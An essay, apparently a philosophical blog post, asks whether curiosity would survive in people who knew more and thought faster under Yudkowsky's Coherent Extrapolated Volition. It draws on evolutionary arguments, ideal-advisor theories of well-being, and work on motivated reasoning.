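Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tried to say what an extremely powerful artificial intelligence should aim at. He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, the box he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

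The full proposal is to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together", that is, had kept influencing one another. It is "coherent" because it calls for action only where these extrapolated wishes largely agree. To explain thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagined someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, she would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, and would prefer that.

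He then extended "thought faster" to cover thinking smarter, for example with more neurons. This is a large change, because a woman who has thought about bananas for an extra week is recognisably the same woman, but nobody knows what she would be like with twice the neurons. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, goes further and imagines people who know everything the machine knows and have considered all the arguments. Such people would have few questions left, so asking whether they would still be curious makes sense only for a smaller improvement.

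Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If a sixteen-year-old girl might use a faster mind to become either a historian or a professional gambler, the extrapolation has a lot of spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree with it, at a medium distance she would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

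Yudkowsky wanted to give less weight to the wishes of people's future selves the more remote those selves were, and to reduce the weight much more for instructions than for warnings. If people's remote future selves would probably prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow, he thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If they would prize mathematics, the same rule would favour keeping the subject alive without making everyone study it. Before he finished the essay, he had doubts about building such rules in from the start, because they might make early mistakes harder to correct.

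### Two arguments from evolution

The evolutionary accounts of curiosity can support opposite predictions about a person with a better mind. The first prediction is that her curiosity would fade:

1. Natural selection set curiosity at the strength that benefited people's ancestors, given what it cost them to find things out.
2. It benefited them because they lacked knowledge they could use.
3. A person who knew much more would gain less from learning something else.
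4. People become less curious when they have less to gain from learning.
5. So a person who knew much more would be less curious.

The opposite prediction draws on Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, which asks why people don't simply want as many descendants as possible. His answer is mainly that evolution is too clumsy to redesign a brain around such a goal, and also that early brains could act only on short-term desires. Selection therefore made animals enjoy things that tended to lead to descendants, such as eating, building nests and "discovering important truths". When human ancestors became able to plan further ahead, they planned how to get these same rewards. Humans now pursue these pleasures for themselves, which is why they invented condoms and still listen to Bach. Applied to curiosity, the argument is that it would persist:

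1. Natural selection made finding things out rewarding in itself.
2. People seek what they find rewarding, whether or not it still has the effect that made it spread.
3. Knowing more and thinking faster would leave this reward in place.
4. A person with a better mind would still meet things that trigger it.
5. So she would still want to find things out.

### Where each argument can fail

Knowing that curiosity evolved because it was useful doesn't tell us whether it would fade in a person who knew more and thought faster. Natural selection is responsible for both a carpenter's calluses and his fingers, but when he retires, his calluses fade because skin thickens only where something keeps rubbing it, while his fingers stay the same length. The argument that curiosity would fade assumes that it needs continued stimulation, as calluses do, and the argument that it would persist assumes that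 it doesn't.

The first argument therefore depends most on its fourth premise, which is about how curiosity works rather than why it evolved. Curiosity responds to present benefits to some extent, since people in the trivia experiments became curious about whatever they expected to need in a test. But people are also curious about things they have no use for, such as who committed a fictional murder.

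*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives an example of the opposite mismatch. Students are often bored by the mathematical explanation of lightning, although it is far more useful than a story about an angry Thor. Human curiosity is much older than science, and evolution has had no time to adjust it. It responds to cues, such as a strange squawk from the bathroom, that used to be a fair guide to what was worth investigating. If those cues remained, a person could stay curious after the benefits of investigating had gone.

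The third premise is also doubtful, because someone who thinks faster can learn in less time. Suppose a woman takes five hours to read a book that is worth 10 to her, so she gains 2 an hour. After she has learned a great deal, a similar book is worth only 4 to her, but she reads it in one hour, so she now gains twice as much an hour. Whether she reads more depends on how much better her other uses of an hour have become. The first premise may also be false, since the best reward for Singh's simulated agents was one for opening boxes, and it never declined, however many boxes they had opened.

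Animals that explored without a food reward are good evidence for the first premise of the argument for persistence. But it is unclear exactly what selection made rewarding, and this matters for the fourth premise. If people enjoy novelty, a better mind might get used to things sooner. If they enjoy making progress, someone who masters each subject in a minute enjoys it for only that long and needs a great many subjects.

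Its second premise is right about sugar, which people still love although it is no longer scarce. But people who have plenty of sugar don't eat it all day, and some give it up. We can infer from the premise that the taste survives, but little about how much sugar anyone will want. The third premise assumes that a cleverer person would leave her own motives alone, but she might decide that she spends too much time on useless questions and try to stop.

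The experiments so far suggest that curiosity about a particular question fades when there is no more to learn, while the general pleasure of finding things out tends to persist regardless. But these experiments tested only people and animals with the minds they already had. Extending either conclusion to a much better mind would require knowing how curiosity works at speeds and levels of knowledge at which it has never operated.

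### Whether Fred has to be curious

Yudkowsky's example works even if Fred isn't curious. He wants a diamond, and may not care which box it came from. "Knew more" describes a calculation that someone else does on his behalf, so Fred never has to learn the facts it uses. In a similar example from Arbital, a man asks a friend for orange juice, and the friend finds only lemonade in the refrigerator and brings him that. The man would have asked for lemonade if he had known, although he never wondered what was in the refrigerator. People's volition could therefore be extrapolated perfectly well even if they abandon online courses or never open a book.

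A person who objects to the calculation is a harder case. Yudkowsky wanted people's wishes to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", and explained that the process should include only the desires and parts of someone's personality that she would want included. The process has to identify these before it can work out what she wants done.

Suppose a woman has declined the test for Huntington's disease and is wondering whether to sell her house and travel. If a machine has her result, works out that she would sell if she knew it, and tells her to sell, she learns what she refused to learn. She may well want the machine to ignore the result. Another woman in her position might not want to hear the result but might want her sister to know it and arrange her pension accordingly. Both women prefer not to know, but only the first objects to anyone acting on the result.

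Yudkowsky discussed a version of Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would still be indignant to find box A empty. He called this version's volition muddled. The woman with the house may accept the risk of selling too late. If she accepts that risk, her wish is clear, and leaving the fact out respects it.

It is less obvious who should decide whether her wish counts. If she decides as she is now, people could rule out any fact that might change their minds. If an informed version of her decides, the process has already used the fact by the time she is consulted. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether a process of this kind should supply full information whether or not the person wants it, and calls this worry fairly minor. It is minor for people who don't care about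 the facts, but less so for people who have deliberately refused them, and almost everyone in the German and Spanish surveys of deliberate ignorance refused to know something.

Yudkowsky suspected that people might come to see some ignorance as a wrong. His list of practices that later generations might regard with horror, as people now regard slavery, included "not knowing the basic laws of physics". A man who has lived happily without physics would need a lot of persuading to agree. Yudkowsky thought that in ordinary life a helpful friend should go no further than the person would readily agree to, and should accept the person's decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. He allowed a machine to go further because he thought people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering.

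### When learning changes what a person values

Fred wants the diamond both before and after he learns where it is. But learning can also change what people want, and *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes this its main complaint. The post compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a pattern of cells on a grid will develop. The hunter-gatherer might have cared about the grid if he had been brought up differently. The post argues that he still has no hidden wish to study it, because people's wants depend on their circumstances. Giving him the scientist's knowledge would then replace the wishes it was supposed to reveal.

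Another of the critic's examples is a person who is inclined to cooperate with a partner until she studies game theory, and then betrays him for a larger payoff. She may have learned how to get what she wanted, or she may have lost her desire to be loyal.

One reply in the comments is that the improved person would say what her earlier self should want, which need not be what she wants for herself. The reply works well for curiosity. A woman who has finished a detective novel is no longer curious about the murderer, but she can tell her sister to read it and refuse to reveal the ending. In the same way, a person with no questions left could advise her earlier self to keep asking them, because she remembers enjoying it.

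The reply is less convincing in the hunter's case. If he became a mathematician, he might advise his earlier self to study grids simply because he now loves them. Another commenter argues that his deeper priorities need not have changed, since people study such puzzles for higher reasons, such as status. On this view, game theory changes a person's behaviour only if it shows her a better way to get what she already wanted, or if she misunderstands it. That must be true of some people. But if any new interest can be explained as a way of serving an old one, it is hard to see what evidence could show that someone's values had changed.

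If the hunter were glad afterwards, that would not settle the matter either, just as it did not for the boy who was made to study statistics. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a pill that makes people care only about making tiny titanium cubes. Anyone who took it would beg not to be changed back, but that is no reason to take it.

A pill that made people love mathematics would be much better than the pill for cubes, though not because the taker would later be grateful. It helps if she can see a reason for each change before she makes it. Yudkowsky's idea of distance partly captures this, because it depends on whether the extrapolation took firm steps as well as on how hard the result is to explain. A woman who learns some algebra, enjoys it, and asks for more has a reason at each stage, unlike one who wakes up one morning in love with algebra.

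### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers debated ideal-advisor theories for years before Yudkowsky wrote. According to Loeb (1995), these theories combine the intuitions that what is good for a person must have some link to what moves her and that her motives are better when she knows the facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's desires by exposing her repeatedly and vividly to the relevant information, and he counted the desires that survived as rational. For example, a man might stop wanting to be a surgeon if he kept in mind that he wanted it only to please his father.

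On Peter Railton's view, a person's good is what his informed self would want him to want, after considering his actual situation, rather than what that self would want for itself. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, illustrates the need for this distinction with an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self wants to spend the day on a hard problem, which has little to do with what would be good for the labourer. Rosati (1995) called such accounts "Ideal Advisor" views and included Brandt's and Railton's among them.

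The labourer's advisor still needs some standard for turning his own tastes into advice. Shemmer points out that a man may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, but that this doesn't show what is good for the neighbour. Asking the advisor to be benevolent doesn't help, because being benevolent means promoting someone's good, which is what the theory was meant to define. The theory also can't require him to leave out whatever the labourer wouldn't enjoy, if enjoyment is part of what it must explain. Shemmer suggests that the advisor should at least be able to justify the advice to somebody the labourer has good reason to trust. This would rule out some of the advice that Yudkowsky would call distant.

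Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. A person's informed self would change over time, so she would have many advisors who might disagree. To judge some lives, an advisor would need to have lived them, and living one life can spoil her judgement of the next. She might try them one at a time, forgetting each before she started another, and then recover all her memories at once. But she would then see each life differently from how she saw it while living it, and recovering the memories might drive her mad. Sobel also worried that an advisor used to an almost perfect life would see an ordinary one as people see severe brain damage, and conclude that her earlier self was better off dead.

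Some of this is less damaging to Yudkowsky's proposal than to the philosophers' theories. As a commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* notes, the philosophers were saying what it is for something to be good, while Yudkowsky needed only a workable estimate of it. Another commenter, who refers to himself as Eliezer, says the original proposal already treated many disagreeing advisors as a kind of spread. He also thinks an advisor should judge an ordinary life by how the person would experience it, not as a loss from the advisor's own position. A chess grandmaster can do something like this when she teaches beginners, although their games would bore her.

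The same commenter doubts that an advisor should adopt the outlook of every life she considers. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, and he doesn't want that to count in its favour. This objection is reasonable, but someone could also raise it against gaining knowledge. A contented fisherman might reject the advice of a self who had become a physicist, on the ground that studying physics had changed his outlook just as heroin would.

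Rosati had a similar worry, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper. To understand how a tactless woman hurts her friends, her advisor must feel empathy. If the woman has none, she may not care what such an advisor wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order it because an imaginary self loves it. Rosati also doubted that one advisor could fairly compare very different lives. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a sympathetic life and an obtuse one means choosing which capacities to develop. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives might have no personality left on which to base a preference.

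These objections apply to curiosity. An advisor comparing a life of inquiry with a life of settled habits would have to know how it feels to wonder about everything and to wonder about very little. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limits these theories remove are important in "shaping our capacity to value in the ways that we do". Curiosity may be the clearest example, since nobody can be curious about something they already know. A fully informed advisor would have to remember or infer what ignorance was like.

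Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, and says that whether real people would care about the advice is an empirical question. He also notes that her arguments apply to an advisor who knows everything about a person's options, and suggests that they might not apply to one who knew all the person was capable of knowing. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* offers another reply by counting a person's ideals among her motives. On this view, a man who rarely wonders about anything might have a reason to listen to a more curious self if he admires his inquisitive grandmother and wishes he were more like her, but he would have no such reason without an ideal of this kind.

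Carlsmith objects that nobody has said which way of improving a person is the right one. He describes human beliefs, values and habits of thought as a jumbled mess that the process of improvement is supposed to sort out, so it isn't easy to add knowledge and leave a person's goals alone, as it would be if the goals were a fixed list in her head. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but once she has read it she will think it opened her eyes. We can't use her values to decide whether "knew more" includes having read the novel, because her values depend on whether she reads it.

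Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, called galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe wants a world of intricate machines that bounce light around in patterns, but he can't explain why to the original Joe, who would be happy with a field of puppies. Galaxy Joe insists that the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He may be right, or his values may have become alien, and Carlsmith sees no fact that settles which it is unless the original Joe decides to trust him. That seems the right response to changes this large. The galaxy Joe case is no reason to distrust the advice about Fred's boxes, because Fred can open them and check.

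### Better judgement or better excuses

Yudkowsky listed both discovering truths and "arguing persuasively" among the things that evolution made rewarding. If Mercier and Sperber are right that reasoning evolved for persuasion, a faster reasoner might just defend her opinions more quickly. To see when this would happen, suppose a woman wants her town to build a bypass. There are 20 good reasons for it and 40 equally good reasons against it, so she is wrong. Every hour she finds a fifth of the remaining reasons for it, but only a twentieth of the remaining reasons against it.

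| Hours of thought at ordinary speed | Reasons found for the bypass | Reasons found against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 13 | 9 |
| 10 | 18 | 16 |
| 20 | 20 | 26 |
| 50 | 20 | 37 |

If she thinks for an hour, she finds two more reasons for her mistaken opinion than against it. With a mind five times as fast, she finds four more in the same hour, so she may become more confident in it. With a mind 50 times as fast, she runs out of reasons for her opinion and finds most of the reasons against it, so she could change her mind. But this happens only if she keeps thinking for the whole hour. If four reasons are enough to satisfy her neighbours, she can stop after little more than a minute with the same opinion.

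There is some evidence that clever people search in this one-sided way. In a 1991 study by David Perkins and colleagues, people with higher IQs gave more reasons for their own side of an issue, but not more for the other side. The study compared different people, so it can't show what would happen if one person's mind sped up.

Talking to someone who disagrees might help the woman more than thinking faster. Suppose she talks to a neighbour who opposes the bypass and has the opposite bias, finding a fifth of the remaining reasons against it and a twentieth of those for it every hour. After five hours at ordinary speed, they would together have about 15 reasons for and 30 against. If people judge other people's arguments better than their own, as Mercier and Sperber hold, she could then see that she was wrong. On their theory, having "grown up farther together" may therefore improve people's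 judgement as much as thinking faster. It would do little for a community in which everyone already agreed, because nobody would look for the reasons against.

In Arbital's version, people could consider more arguments and assess whether they were valid. Assessing them is the harder part, and thinking faster doesn't guarantee it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but makes up the excuse that Steve hurts people. If the only change were that Fred thought faster, he might produce a better excuse. Yudkowsky's solution depends on Fred's belief that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and on his wish to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

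In this case, the result depends on self-knowledge and the wish to be better. Faster thought is more useful when ideas can be tested against the world. The person with the ropes and the teddy bear can see whether she gets the banana, and she can't argue her way to it if the ropes are too short. Faster thought should therefore improve people's engineering more reliably than their politics. It may also appeal to people with little curiosity, since someone who enjoys winning arguments could want a quicker mind for that alone.

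### The drive, its work and our approval of it

Soares also wrote *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, which separates three things people call curiosity: an evolved drive, the useful work it does, such as noticing surprises and attending to them until they make sense, and something people value for itself. The post, like his essay with Yudkowsky, is mainly about machines, but the distinction also helps in thinking about what a person who knew more and thought faster would want.

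A careful person can discover some of what curiosity would lead her to discover without feeling curious. For example, a night watchman with no interest in strange noises might learn from experience that some of them matter. He could then make it a rule to investigate every crash, and to look into faint creaks when he is passing anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently clever mind could refine rules like these until they were better than instinct at identifying what was worth knowing. If a person became that clever, she would no longer need to be curious in order to learn.

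She might keep her curiosity anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people approve of curiosity as well as enjoying it. People feel some kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the rubbish, and many think knowledge is worth having for its own sake. This approval depends on different parts of the mind from the drive, and partly on culture. People don't approve of everything they enjoy. A man who loves gossip may wish he didn't, and if he could choose his desires, he might remove that one and keep his interest in birds.

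A person who could change her own motives might drop a strong drive that she despised or protect a weak one that she loved, so the fate of her curiosity would depend partly on whether she approved of it. Both arguments from evolution mostly leave this out. The argument that curiosity would fade is about whether it would still be useful, and the argument that it would persist is about whether the drive would survive. Under Yudkowsky's condition that people be more like those they wish they were, her opinion of her curiosity would strongly influence the result. Since people often admire curiosity and seldom wish to be rid of it, most of those who have it would probably want to keep some. They might also redirect it. For example, a medical student might make herself as curious about biochemistry as she is about her friends' love affairs.

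This gives an incurious person no reason to become curious. Yudkowsky and Soares compare being offered a new drive to being offered a drug that makes people delighted whenever they open a car door. Drivers already open car doors when they need to, and few would want the drug, even though they would enjoy it once they took it. The watchman could see curiosity the same way. He would want it only if he already cared about something it would bring him, such as relief from boredom on long nights or the company of his inquisitive daughter.

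People who differ this much might still differ after they had learned more and thought faster. Arbital gives pizza toppings as an example of a disagreement that the proposal should leave alone. Nearly everyone might agree that nobody should be prevented from learning, and the proposal could then act on that. But if they still disagreed about how much it was good to know, it would leave that choice to each person, so one woman could spend a century studying estate maps while her neighbour lay in the sun.
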